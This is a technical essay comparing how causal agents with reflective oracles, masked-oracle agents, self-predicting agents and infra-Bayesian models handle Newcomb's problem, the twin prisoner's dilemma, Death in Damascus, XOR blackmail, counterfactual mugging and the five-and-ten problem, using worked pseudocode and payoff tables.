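| Newcomb's problem | two-box | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | −9 | 0 |
| Death in Damascus | stay with probability 0.5005 | $499.50 | $0 |
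| XOR blackmail | refuse | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | $0 | $4,950 |
| Five-and-ten problem | take the $10 | $10 | $10 |

In Newcomb's problem, the world program calls the agent twice, once for the prediction and once for the act. With a perfect predictor, it is

```
W():      guess = A()
          box = $1,000,000 if guess is "one-box", otherwise $0
          act = A()
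          return box, plus $1,000 if act is "two-box"
```

W_A(a):   the same program, with "act = a" in place of "act = A()"
```

Only the second call changes in W_A. The guess still comes from A(), so its probabilities are the same whichever act the agent considers, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. Because $1,000 is small relative to the largest possible payoff, after rescaling E returns "two-box" with a probability only slightly above one half. The oracle's answer is still certain, since any probability above one half is enough. The agent therefore always two-boxes, the predictor's call also returns "two-box", and the agent receives $1,000. If the predictor reverses his guess 1% of the time, the agent receives $11,000 on average.

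With reflective oracles, a CDT agent two-boxes even when the model includes the link between the agent and the predictor. In a causal network, one might suspect that it two-boxes because the graph omits this link. Here, the same program produces the guess and the act, and the agent uses that program to work out the guess. It still two-boxes because supposing a different act changes only the call that produces the act, not the one that produces the guess. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Bayesian agents in this framework as decoupled, meaning that they don't treat themselves as part of their environment, even if they have a model of themselves. Supposing instead that the oracle's answer was different, or conditioning on its own act, can make the agent one-box.

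The twins' world has the same two calls:

```
W():      mine = A()
          twin's = A()
          return my payoff from the two acts
```

W_A replaces the first call. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the twin's call returns. The payoffs range from −10 to 1, so after rescaling the difference is 1/11, and E returns "defect" with probability 6/11. Both copies defect, and each gets −9. This is the only Nash equilibrium.

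### Death and the oracle's coin

In Death in Damascus, one call to A() gives the agent's act and another gives Death's destination. Let p be the probability that A() returns "stay". The two acts have the same values as in the ordinary network. If p is above 0.5005, fleeing is better, so the oracle must return "flee" and p must be 0. If p is below 0.5005, staying is better, so p must be 1. Both cases contradict their assumption about p, so p must be 0.5005, where both acts are worth $499.50.

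Arbital's *Death in Damascus* calls randomising the standard reply to CDT's instability in this problem. Skyrms's deliberating agent also reached 0.5005, but only by taking small steps, and it then needed a random device. An agent with a reflective oracle doesn't need the steps, because the oracle's answers already meet the fixed-point conditions, which resemble the test for ratifiability. The oracle also randomises for the agent.

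The agent in this program does earn $499.50 on average. Death runs the agent's program perfectly, but his call and the agent's are independent, so he learns the probability that the agent will stay but not how the coin will fall this time. He therefore goes to the right city only about half the time, which means the program doesn't model the perfect predictor in the story.

This also means that Ahmed's variant, in which fleeing is free and the agent can pay $1 for a coin toss that Death can't predict, is no longer an objection to the causal agent. The agent declines the coin, but the oracle already provides an equivalent one for free. The agent goes to each city half the time and averages $500, which is $1 more than an agent that buys the coin.

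Now suppose Death can see the oracle's coin, so that his call always returns the same answer as the agent's. If the agent compares its acts as before, p is still 0.5005 and each act still seems worth $499.50. But in this case, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* assumes, the agent always dies and loses about 50 cents on average.

The modeller also can't represent this Death within the original framework by having the world program reuse a single call for both the act and the destination. If W_A replaced only the act and drew the destination from a fresh call, running it on the agent's actual act would give a Death who is right only half the time, so W() = W_A(A()) would be false. If W_A replaced both, the equation would hold, but the agent's act would determine where Death goes, and the agent would stay. With independent calls, a causal agent can't face a Death who foresees its coin unless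 the modeller gives up that equation.

The online post *Dicing with death*, which discusses Ahmed's case and is sympathetic to CDT, accepts a similar limit. It argues that if Death also predicts how an undecided agent will end up choosing, CDT seems to permit no choice and no state of indecision. It calls this "a little awkward" but still finds the verdict intuitively appealing.

### The letter and the coin toss as programs

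In XOR blackmail, the agent chooses after the letter has arrived, so the world program should produce only worlds in which it does arrive. One way is to start again whenever no letter comes:

```
W():      termites = yes with probability 1%, otherwise no
          guess = A()
          send a letter if termites = no and guess is "pay",
              or if termites = yes and guess is "refuse"
          if there is no letter, start again
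          act = A()
          return −$1,000,000 if termites = yes, otherwise $0,
              minus $1,000 if act is "pay"
```

The oracle's conditions apply only to programs that halt with probability 1. This program meets that requirement because each attempt has at least a 1% chance of producing a letter, whatever the agent's probability of paying.

W_A replaces the act in the next-to-last instruction and does not change the guess. Paying costs $1,000 whether or not there are termites, so the oracle returns "refuse" with certainty. The predictor's call then also returns "refuse", so a letter arrives only when there are termites. W_A again includes the impossible case in which an agent with termites gets a letter and pays, but this does no harm here because refusing is also the better policy.

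In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen heads has a very short world program. It calls A() and returns −$100 for "pay" and $0 for "refuse", so the agent refuses. Keeping the coin toss in the program doesn't help:

```
W():      toss a fair coin
          if heads, return −$100 if A() is "pay", otherwise $0
          if tails, return $10,000 if A() is "pay", otherwise $0
```

The call on heads is the agent's act, and the call on tails is the predictor's simulation. W_A replaces only the call on heads, which makes paying worse than refusing by $50 on average. The oracle again returns "refuse", and the agent gets nothing on tails.

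The two calls in this program look alike, and only the modeller's description of the story identifies the first as the act. If the modeller had marked the second call as the act, the agent would have chosen to pay. The labels matter in Newcomb's problem too, where replacing the guess instead of the act would make the agent one-box. A world program therefore shows where the agent's code runs, but the modeller has to specify which of those runs the agent controls.

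### Twenty dollars or fifteen

Fallenstein and colleagues work through only one example of a single agent's choice, and it is close to the five-and-ten problem. The world returns $20 if the agent performs act 0 and $15 otherwise, so W_A(0) returns $20 and W_A(1) returns $15. Dividing by 20 gives utilities of 1 and 0.75, so E returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375. This is below one half, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent gets $20.

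In the five-and-ten problem, let act 0 be taking the $5 and act 1 be taking the $10. Dividing the payoffs by 10 gives utilities of 0.5 and 1. E then returns 1 with probability 0.75, so the agent takes the $10.

In *Embedded Agency*, the agent found a spurious proof that led it to take the $5, which made the proof's conclusion true. E runs W_A(1) instead of relying on such a proof, and W_A(1) returns $10 whatever A() would return. If the oracle answered that the agent should take the $5, the agent would take it, but E would still return 1 with probability 0.75, so the answer would violate the first condition. This prevents the wrong belief from making itself true. An agent that conditions on its act lacks this protection, as the online post *edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* points out.

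The causal agent's protection depends on how the modeller writes W_A, just as it depended on the payoff table in the ordinary network. If W_A wrongly returns nothing for taking the $10, the agent takes the $5. The requirement that W() = W_A(A()) doesn't rule this out, because it constrains W_A only for the act the agent performs.

The modeller avoids this mistake if she copies the world program and changes only the agent's call. That is easy when the program contains a clearly marked call to A(). Fallenstein and colleagues also imagine a robot in a simulated physical world, where the modeller would replace the output signal of the robot's decision-making component. She would have to find that component and its signal in the physics before she could write W_A, and the oracle doesn't help her find them.

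## Reflective oracles with agents that control their predictions

A reflective oracle determines what the agent's program returns, but not what a predictor would have expected if the program had returned something else. The causal agent assumes that changing its act would leave the result of the predictor's oracle call the same, so it two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Two other methods use the same kind of oracle but let the prediction vary with the act. One changes the oracle's answer about the agent in every call that requests it. The other leaves the oracle unchanged and treats the act as evidence about which program the agent is running.

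### Changing the answer everywhere

As before, the agent performs whichever act O(E, 1/2) returns, where E is a program that compares the two acts. A masked oracle answers every query as O does, except that it returns 1 with a chosen probability q on the query (E, 1/2). Building the agent takes four steps.

1. Write the world as a program W(O), in which the act and any prediction of it come from calls to O. Rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1.
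2. Define O₁ as the masked oracle with q = 1 and O₀ as the one with q = 0.
3. Let E return 1 with probability [u(W(O₁)) − u(W(O₀)) + 1] / 2, and 0 otherwise.
4. Perform the act that the real oracle returns for O(E, 1/2).

The masks exist only inside E's calculation. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the world program is

```
W(O):   act = O(E, 1/2)
        guess = O(E, 1/2)
        return $1,000,000 if guess is "one-box", otherwise $0,
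            plus $1,000 if act is "two-box"
```

Both calls make the same query, so a mask changes both. The program returns $1,000 under the mask for two-boxing and $1,000,000 under the mask for one-boxing. After rescaling, E returns "two-box" with a probability of about 0.1%. The oracle must therefore return "one-box", and the agent gets $1,000,000. With a 1% error, the expected payoffs are $11,000 for two-boxing and $990,000 for one-boxing.

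The twins' acts also come from two calls with the same question. Masking gives 0 for cooperating and −9 for defecting, so E returns "defect" with probability 1/11 and both copies cooperate. For the causal agent, this probability was 6/11.

### An indirect predictor and a rewritten twin

The method depends on how the predictor words his question. Suppose that he asks about the agent's whole program A, which consists of the call O(E, 1/2), instead of asking about E:

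```
W(O):   act = O(E, 1/2)
        guess = O(A, 1/2)
        return $1,000,000 if guess is "one-box", otherwise $0,
            plus $1,000 if act is "two-box"
```

Under the real oracle, the two questions have the same answer whenever the agent's act is certain. But the mask replaces only the answer about E, so the guess is the same under both masks. Two-boxing therefore looks better by $1,000, and the agent two-boxes. The real oracle then returns "two-box" for A as well, so the opaque box is empty.

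The second failure involves a twin whose program is equivalent to the agent's but written differently. Let E′ be E with an extra line that does nothing:

```
W(O):   mine = O(E, 1/2)
        twin's = O(E′, 1/2)
        return my payoff from the two acts
```

The mask for E does not change the answer about E′, so defecting looks better by 1. E returns "defect" with probability 6/11, and E′ does the same because it is equivalent to E. Both twins therefore defect and get −9, though they would cooperate without the one useless line of code.

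In both cases, the masked oracle is no longer reflective, because it has a new answer about E but old answers to questions that depend on E. One could instead require an altered oracle O′ that gives the chosen answer about E, is still reflective, and otherwise resembles O as closely as possible, but such an oracle may not exist. If a program M always returns 1, every reflective oracle returns 1 for O(M, 1/2), so none can represent the supposition that the answer is 0. Likewise, if E would still return "two-box" with a probability below one half under O′, then O′ cannot return "two-box" for it. The agent is again supposing something false about its own program, as in the five-and-ten problem.

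Agents that search for proofs have a device for this, called playing chicken with the universe. If such an agent proves that it will not perform some act, it performs that act, so a consistent proof system cannot rule out any act in advance. It is an open question whether E could be built so that a suitable O′ always exists.

A partial repair, worked out here, uses the existence theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues, which lets one fix any answer about E and complete the rest of the oracle around it. Program A then returns the fixed answer, so the oracle must give the same answer about A, and the indirect predictor's guess follows the act. The rewritten twin remains a problem because the oracle's answer about E′ must match what E′ computes, not the answer fixed for E. There may also be many ways to complete the oracle. Two completions could differ about which side of the road some unrelated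 drivers choose, and the agent would count that difference as an effect of its act. Finally, although E can easily simulate a mask, the theorem gives it no way to compute a completion.

### An agent that predicts its own acts

The second method starts from beliefs about what the agent itself will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the word "universe" for a hypothesis that gives probabilities both for the agent's acts and for what it observes after them. If w(λ) is the weight of universe λ, the agent's probability for a history h of acts and observations is

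ρ(h) = Σ_λ w(λ) · λ(h)

At each decision, the agent then does the following.

1. For each act a, revise the weights as if it had just performed a: w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).
2. Use the revised weights to predict the observations and payoffs that would follow.
3. Perform the act with the highest expected payoff.
4. Revise the weights using the act it performed and what it then observed.

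This is Everitt and colleagues' action-evidential theory with an explicit model of the agent added. An agent that skipped the first step and revised its weights only on observations would follow CDT.

The oracle lets the agent include itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, applies the method to Solomonoff induction, which treats every program as a hypothesis and gives shorter ones more weight. AIXI is too complex to be one of the programs it considers, so an AIXI-like agent might never learn to predict its own actions. If the hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle, the agent is one of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the same construction and also proves that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor, which predicts programs that can consult it.

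Self-prediction has uses outside Newcomb-like problems. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up nuclear sites, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its actions but doesn't predict them, so it would keep returning to these rooms, planning to behave properly each time. A self-predicting robot can learn that its plans fail there.

An agent's act is evidence about the predictor's guess because the agent is uncertain about its own program, not because the oracle randomises. Suppose the agent is certain that it runs a program that one-boxes half the time, and that the predictor calls the same program. The two calls are independent, so the act reveals nothing about the guess. Conditioning on the act gives an expected payoff of $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. Now suppose the agent doesn't know whether its program always one-boxes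 or always two-boxes. Its act then reveals the program and therefore the guess, so the expected payoffs are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls beliefs coupled if the agent's policy carries information about its surroundings. The degree of coupling in a universe with policy π and environment ν is

S = log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

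If S is zero for every universe, the self-predicting agent behaves exactly like one that treats itself as separate from the world, and it defects against its twin. The argument for coupled beliefs is that a universe with two copies of one program has a description about half as long as a universe with two different programs, so a preference for simple hypotheses gives the universe with copies more weight. Wyeth shows that with reflective-oracle programs, joint beliefs about policy and environment agree with separate beliefs up to a constant factor, and concludes that the choice makes surprisingly little difference. This conclusion is reasonable for an agent with a long history to learn from, but in a game that the twins play once, a constant factor can decide whether they cooperate.

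### Learning that the other player is a copy

In the problem as stated, each twin knows that the other is a copy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies the case where they have to find this out. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round, so fear of retaliation can't make either of them cooperate. Each gives probability α to the hypothesis that the other runs the same policy as itself, and probability 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same range of policies.

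Let mₖ be the probability that a randomly drawn policy defects for k rounds against an opponent that also defects. After k rounds of joint defection, the probability that the players are copies is

α / (α + (1 − α) · mₖ)

With the payoffs used here, cooperating is better once this exceeds 10%. In the first round m₀ is 1, so an agent cooperates immediately if α is above 10%. If α is 5%, both agents defect at first. Each round of matching acts is further evidence that they are copies, and they switch to cooperation once mₖ falls below about 47%. If it never falls that far, because too many of the policies always defect, they defect forever. (The original example has payoffs of 2 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection, and 3 and 0 when only one defects, which raises the required probability to 50%.)

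The general theorems assume a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth. A grain of uncertainty means that ρ gives every history and act a positive probability. A grain of truth here means that ρ(h) is always at least some fixed positive fraction of the true probability of h in the universe that includes the agent. The agent's predictions then converge to the truth, including its predictions about itself.

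If the players also see each other's acts and know their payoffs, their play comes arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player's policy is optimal given its own conditional expectations, and its beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens. Beliefs about acts that never happen come from a limit of positive probabilities, as in Spohn's dependency equilibria. In an embedded equilibrium, the players also take those beliefs from one shared distribution over possible universes. Their play approaches an embedded equilibrium if they all start with the same ρ. Cooperation between the twins is an embedded equilibrium if their acts always match under the shared distribution in the limit, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium. If the players observe different things and may be wrong about their payoffs, the theorems guarantee only a weaker, subjective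 equilibrium in which their private histories work like correlated signals.

A causal agent can also come to cooperate in that last setting if one of its hypotheses is that its surroundings copy whatever it does. It cooperates because it thinks its action causes the other player's. This belief is false, but nothing the agent observes contradicts it. Wyeth had not yet studied games between copies, but suggested that they would require a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle.

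### After the letter and after the toss

The masked-oracle results for Newcomb's problem and the twins are published, as are the conditioning results for the twins. The other entries in this table come from applying the same definitions, assuming that the predictor asks about E directly and, for conditioning, that the agent is unsure of its own program.

| Problem | Masked oracle | Conditioning on the act | Better policy |
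|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one-box | one-box | one-box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Death in Damascus | stay | stay | stay |
| XOR blackmail | refuse or pay | pay | refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | pay or refuse | refuse | pay |
| Five-and-ten problem | take the $10 | depends on the prior | take the $10 |

In XOR blackmail, the masked agent's choice depends on where the world program begins. The causal agent's program restarted whenever no letter came, so every completed run ended with a letter. With that program, the mask changes the guess, and the guess determines which runs are completed. The mask for paying produces letters only when there are no termites, and the agent loses $1,000, whereas the mask for refusing produces them only when there are termites, and it loses $1,000,000. The agent therefore pays.

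If the program instead begins before the letter and includes the runs in which no letter comes, the expected loss is $10,990 under the mask for paying and $10,000 under the mask for refusing, so the agent refuses. The starting point also matters in the mugging. A program that includes the coin toss gives an expected $4,950 for paying and nothing for refusing, whereas one that begins after heads gives −$100 for paying and nothing for refusing. The mask makes the prediction match the act, but the modeller still has to decide whether the agent reasons from before or after its observation.

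A self-predicting agent has no such choice, because the letter and the coin are observations and it has already updated its weights on them. It therefore pays the blackmailer and refuses the mugger, as EDT did in the causal networks.

Repetition changes this, because a self-predicting agent's act is also evidence about its later acts. Suppose the agent thinks its program either always pays or always refuses, and the predictor reads the program in each round. Paying the mugger now costs $100 but shows that the agent always pays, which is worth $4,950 in each later round. It therefore pays if the chance of another round after each one is above about 2%. In XOR blackmail, refusing now is evidence of $1,000,000 in damage, and always refusing saves only $990 in each later round, so the agent refuses only if it expects more than 1,009 further rounds. A causal agent would refuse in both problems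 however many rounds there were, because its act doesn't change the program that the predictor reads.

The agent can match the benchmark in a single round by using updateless EDT, which conditions on a policy before observing anything. In a self-predicting model, the agent's first act would be to choose a response, so its weights would cover all four combinations of response and termites, or of response and coin. The averages conditional on each response would then equal the benchmark figures. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves out both policy-evidential theory and FDT, on the grounds that they are hard to formalise for an agent that acts step by step. Another published agent with a reflective oracle chooses its own rule for estimating the payoffs of acts it doesn't take. It earns as much as possible in a family of problems where the payoff depends only on its act and a hidden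 state, but it too refuses to pay the mugger.

Choosing early does not correct every mistake that conditioning can cause. The online post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes a population of robots that all value being destroyed at −100. Half value smoking at 10 and the other half at −1. A hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether it smokes or not. Each robot calculates with its own preferences, but its model of the world doesn't include them, so it learns which kind it is only from its actions. If all the robots condition on their actions and explore at random, smoke-lovers end up smoking only one and a half times as often as they would from exploration alone. They give up nearly all the benefit of smoking to avoid evidence that they are smoke-lovers, and there is no earlier point at which choosing a policy would help. A commenter replies that the fault lies in the robots' design, because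 they are unsure what they value when they estimate the danger but certain of it when they add up the payoffs.

### Acts the agent expects never to perform

The masked agent takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. Because no predictor makes queries about the agent, the masks give the same comparison that the causal agent made. The masked agent doesn't need to assign a probability to its own action or prove anything about it.

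A self-predicting agent divides by ρ(a | h), so it needs a grain of uncertainty to keep that probability above zero. Wyeth points out that reflective-oracle induction provides this automatically, since it never gives a finite history probability zero. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, including one universe in which everything happens at random is also enough. It is still an open question what happens as learning drives the probability of an action towards zero.

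That makes the calculation possible but doesn't make it right. Suppose that nearly all the weight is on a universe where the agent takes the $5 and receives it, and the rest is on a random universe where every act yields $0, $5 or $10 with equal probability. If the agent takes the $10, it must be in the random universe, where it expects $5, so it has no reason to switch. If the remaining weight is instead on a universe where taking the $10 yields nothing, the agent has a reason not to take it. The agent's expectation for an act it never performs depends entirely on the universes in which it would perform that act, however little weight they have.

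A grain of truth doesn't rule out taking the $5, because the universe in which the agent takes the $5 may be the true one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that when agents can be wrong about payoffs, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. Taking the $5 forever is therefore a subjective embedded equilibrium. The shared beliefs of an embedded equilibrium exclude this policy only if whoever specifies them gives the right payoff for taking the $10.

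The random universe can also make a good choice unstable. In Death in Damascus, an agent that expects to stay will associate fleeing with a universe where Death goes to either city at random. Fleeing then looks worth $499 and staying $0. Staying is stable only if Death foresaw that the agent would flee in most of the universes where it does.

Agents that rely on predictions of their later acts have a related problem, which Wyeth illustrates with someone who wants to cross to another island. She is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water she could choose to sink. If she isn't sure that she would swim, she may never jump in, and so never learn that she would. An agent that plans all its acts together avoids this problem, but can no longer predict that radiation will make it misbehave. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent confident enough in its own future choices is nearly optimal, but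 has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem holds as stated. An earlier convergence proof for self-predicting agents assumed that their forecasts of their own later performance don't become much worse after an unusual act. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that this assumption fails for Solomonoff-style beliefs, and avoids needing it by having the agent plan further ahead as time passes.

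Occasional slips would correct the belief about the $10. Wyeth notes that if interference always has a fixed chance of producing any act, the agent's estimate of each act's value converges to the true value. But, as with deliberate exploration, the agent would learn to two-box from slips that Newcomb's predictor didn't foresee. The uncertainty that leads a self-predicting agent to one-box has to be about which program it is running, and the slips that correct its belief about the $10 carry no information about that.

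## Infra-Bayesian models when the agent observes nothing before acting

A self-predicting agent needs probabilities for what its own program will do, and in the five-and-ten problem, badly chosen probabilities could make it keep taking the $5. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need these probabilities. Its model allows the predictor to expect any policy and excludes only the cases in which the prediction is wrong. Vanessa Kosoy developed this approach with Alex Appel as part of a theory of how an agent can learn about a world too complex for it to describe.

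An agent can't have a perfect model of itself, because if it could predict its own action, it could also do the opposite. Kosoy gives another reason in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. The agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each of them must be easier to compute than the agent itself. Reflective oracles let agents model each other, but Kosoy considers this fragile because the agents must agree in advance on an oracle and a prior.

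An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe, and averaging several of them produces another hypothesis of the same kind. A Bayesian agent is in effect certain that the world is simple enough for it to compute. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. For example, a hypothesis about an endless sequence of bits might be that every even-numbered bit is 0. This hypothesis corresponds to the set of all probability distributions under which those bits are certain to be 0, whatever the distributions imply about the odd-numbered bits. The agent has an ordinary prior over such sets, but assigns no probabilities to the distributions within a set.

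### Sets of distributions and the worst case

Suppose a gambler knows only that a bent coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.45. One ticket pays $10 on heads and another pays $10 on tails. The heads ticket is worth between $3.00 and $4.50 on average, and the tails ticket between $5.50 and $7.00. If she values each ticket by its worst case, she will pay up to $3.00 for heads and $5.50 for tails. If the heads ticket costs $4 and the tails ticket costs $6, she buys neither. A Bayesian who settled on a probability of 0.375 would value the tails ticket at $6.25 and buy it.

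The gambler would pay up to $10 for the pair, although the most she would pay for each ticket separately adds up to only $8.50. The heads ticket is worth least when the probability of heads is 0.3, and the tails ticket when it is 0.45, but the coin has only one probability of heads. Together the tickets pay $10 whatever that probability is. Her worst case is the least favourable probability, so she does not assume that each ticket will lose.

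*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an online introduction, calls a closed and convex set of probability distributions a credal set. "Convex" means that it contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it contains its limits. If C is such a set, the agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

min over P in C of Σₒ P_π(o) · u(o)

where P_π gives the probabilities of the outcomes under policy π. If the true distribution is in C, the agent earns at least this much on average. Judging policies by their best case would give no such guarantee.

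Worst-case evaluation alone does not produce one-boxing. If the opaque box may be full or empty whatever the agent does, one-boxing yields at worst $0 and two-boxing at worst $1,000, so the agent two-boxes. The model must also represent the predictor's accuracy. This is awkward because hypotheses in reinforcement learning normally specify what the agent will observe after each act. Kosoy points out to Filan that such hypotheses can't directly represent a match between something already in the world and the act the agent is about to choose.

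### Contributions and missing probability

The newer version of the theory solves this by letting probability disappear. A contribution θ on a finite set of outcomes gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers may add up to less than 1:

Σₓ θ(x) ≤ 1

The missing part represents the probability of a logical contradiction. A contribution that sums to 1 is an ordinary probability distribution, and the zero contribution, which assigns 0 to every outcome, represents a case that can't happen.

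This version uses losses from 0 to 1 instead of payoffs, with 0 for the best outcome. The expected loss of a contribution is

E_θ[L] = Σₓ θ(x) · L(x)

Suppose that winning has a loss of 0 and losing a loss of 1, and that θ assigns them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. The expected loss is 0.3. Conditioning on no contradiction would rescale the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6 and give an expected loss of 0.6. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't rescale, so the missing probability of 0.5 counts as zero loss.

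A supracontribution Θ is a set of contributions that meets three conditions:

- It contains the zero contribution.
- It is closed and convex.
- If it contains θ, it also contains every contribution that is nowhere larger than θ.

The expected loss of a set of contributions is the largest expected loss of any contribution in the set. Losses are never negative, so making a contribution smaller can't increase its expected loss. A modeller can therefore write down the few contributions that matter and add the others the definition requires without changing any result.

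A supracontribution is also a fuzzy set of probability distributions, since a distribution can belong to it to a degree, which isn't possible in a credal set. The degree of membership is the largest number p for which p times the distribution is in the supracontribution. In the example, the distribution with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 has degree of membership 1/2 in the smallest supracontribution that contains θ.

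### From a problem to a model

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses these objects to model problems in which someone predicts the agent's policy. It calls the model a supra-POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that can't see the full state of its surroundings. The construction has seven steps.

1. List the agent's policies and possible observations, with the payoff as the last observation. Write the problem as a rule ν that gives the probabilities of the next observation for each policy and each sequence of earlier observations.
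2. Rescale the payoffs as losses between 0 and 1.
3. Let each state of the model consist of a predicted policy and the observations so far. The agent sees only the latest observation.
4. Begin with no observations and complete uncertainty about the predicted policy. The starting supracontribution contains every probability distribution over the policies.
5. When the agent acts, compare its act with the one that the predicted policy prescribes. If they agree, keep the predicted policy and use ν for the next observation. If they disagree, return the zero contribution.
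6. If the agent faces the problem repeatedly, go back to step 4 after each round.
7. For each policy the agent could follow, find the largest expected loss over all the starting distributions. Choose the policy for which this is smallest.

If the agent observes nothing before its only act, a predicted policy is either right or wrong. A wrong one leads to the zero contribution and adds no loss. The right one leads to the loss that ν assigns to the agent's policy, which can't be below zero. The largest expected loss is therefore always the one for the right prediction. In every problem of this kind, the model ranks the policies exactly as the benchmark does. (When the agent observes something first, this holds only under a further condition, called pseudocausality.)

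### Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor

The agent has two policies, one-boxing and two-boxing. Under ν, one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 with certainty and two-boxing to $1,000. No other payoff occurs, so the losses are 0 and 1. The predicted policy and the agent's policy can combine in four ways:

| Predicted policy | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| one-box | $1,000,000, loss 0 | zero contribution, loss 0 |
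| two-box | zero contribution, loss 0 | $1,000, loss 1 |

Let w be the starting probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. The agent's expected loss is 0 for every w if it one-boxes, and w if it two-boxes. Since w can be as large as 1, the worst-case expected loss is 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box.

Unlike an intervention on the act, this calculation gives no weight to two-boxing with a full box. The table includes that case, so the agent can consider it, but it can never be the worst case.

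Modelling a predictor who errs 1% of the time requires no new formalism if the modeller includes the error in ν. One-boxing then yields $1,000,000 with probability 99% and nothing with probability 1%, while two-boxing yields $1,000 with probability 99% and $1,001,000 with probability 1%. With losses running from 0 for $1,001,000 to 1 for $0, the expected loss is about 0.011 for one-boxing and 0.989 for two-boxing. The state must then contain the policy the predictor examined, not his guess. If it contained his guess, step 5 would treat his mistakes as contradictions, although they do occur in this version.

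### A copy as a predictor

The construction can treat the other copy as a predictor whose forecast is that copy's own act, although it doesn't mention twins. The predicted policy is then what the twin does. If the copies are exact, ν gives 0 for cooperating and −9 for defecting, and any mismatch leads to the zero contribution, so the agent cooperates. If the twin matches the agent's act only with probability r, the modeller can include the mismatches in ν. Cooperation is then better when r is above 55%, the same threshold as when the agent conditioned on its act.

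The contribution is zero only because the modeller chose to treat a mismatch as impossible. If the twin could do anything, the worst outcome would be −10 for cooperating and −9 for defecting, so the agent would defect. The modeller makes the same choice when picking between the logical and physical graphs.

An agent that doesn't know which description is right can give both a probability. Let c be its probability that the other player is an exact copy, with the remaining probability on the hypothesis that the other player could do anything. The agent finds the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages, which gives

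- cooperating: −10 × (1 − c)
- defecting: −9

The infra-Bayesian agent cooperates if c is above 10%, the same threshold as for the self-predicting agent. Unlike that agent, it reaches the threshold without predicting how an unrelated player would act.

Kosoy told Filan that she expected she could prove that infra-Bayesian players in non-cooperative games end up using only rationalisable strategies. These are strategies a player could justify by some belief about what equally reasonable opponents will do. Defecting is the twins' only rationalisable strategy, since it is better by 1 against any fixed act. The expected result would therefore suit players who model each other as opponents, but not players who treat a mismatch as a contradiction.

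### Five-and-ten without the program

In the five-and-ten problem, ν gives $5 for the policy of taking the $5 and $10 for the policy of taking the $10. The losses are 1 and 0, so the agent takes the $10. Nobody predicts the agent, so the modeller could leave the predicted policy out of the state and get the same result.

The model contains the agent's policies and what each yields, but not the program that selects one. No sentence in the model describes what the program will output, so Löb's theorem does not apply. The model assigns no probabilities to the agent's acts, so the agent never divides by the probability of taking the $10.

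If the modeller keeps the predicted policy, the model includes a state in which the agent is predicted to take the $5 but takes the $10. The proof-searching agent went wrong in this case. The infra-Bayesian model assigns no loss to a contradiction, so the contradiction can't make taking the $10 look worse.

This protection doesn't extend to genuine doubt about the payoff. Suppose a single hypothesis allows the $10 act to pay anything from $0 to $10. Its worst case is $0, so the agent takes a certain $5 and learns nothing about the alternative. A mixture of hypotheses can correct this over many rounds. Suppose the agent gives probability h to the correct payoffs and the rest to the hypothesis that the $10 act could pay any amount in that range in each round. One policy is to take the $10 act until it pays less than $10, then take the $5 from then on. Over n rounds, this policy earns 10n dollars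 if the payoffs are as stated, and at least 5(n − 1) dollars otherwise. Always taking the $5 earns 5n dollars. Trying the $10 act is therefore better when n is greater than (1 − h)/h. If h is 10%, ten rounds are enough.

Unlike epsilon-exploration, this trial is part of a policy the agent chose for its value over all the rounds. A perfect predictor would foresee it. But the agent still needs to give some weight to a hypothesis with the right payoff for the $10.

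### Death and a private coin

With no random device, the agent in Death in Damascus has two policies. Death will be waiting in whichever city the agent chooses, so staying yields $0 and fleeing yields −$1. The agent stays. It doesn't forecast its own act, so it doesn't waver between the cities. In the variant where it can climb Mount Olympus instead, it climbs the mountain.

If the agent has a fair coin, the toss has to be modelled as an observation, because the construction has no random policies. A policy then specifies what to do on heads and on tails, such as staying on heads and fleeing on tails. Whether such a policy helps depends on what Death can see, which the modeller has to specify in ν.

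If Death knows the policy but can't see the coin, he must choose the same city for heads and tails. If he goes to Damascus, the agent gets $0 on heads and $999 on tails. If he goes to Aleppo, the agent gets $1,000 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Both average $499.50, so the modeller needn't decide where Death goes when the policy gives him no reason to prefer either city. If Death can see the coin, he always goes to the agent's city, and the agent gets $0 on heads and loses $1 on tails.

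| Policy | Death can't see the coin | Death sees the coin |
|---|---|---|
| always stay | $0 | $0 |
| always flee | −$1 | −$1 |
| stay on heads, flee on tails | $499.50 | −$0.50 |

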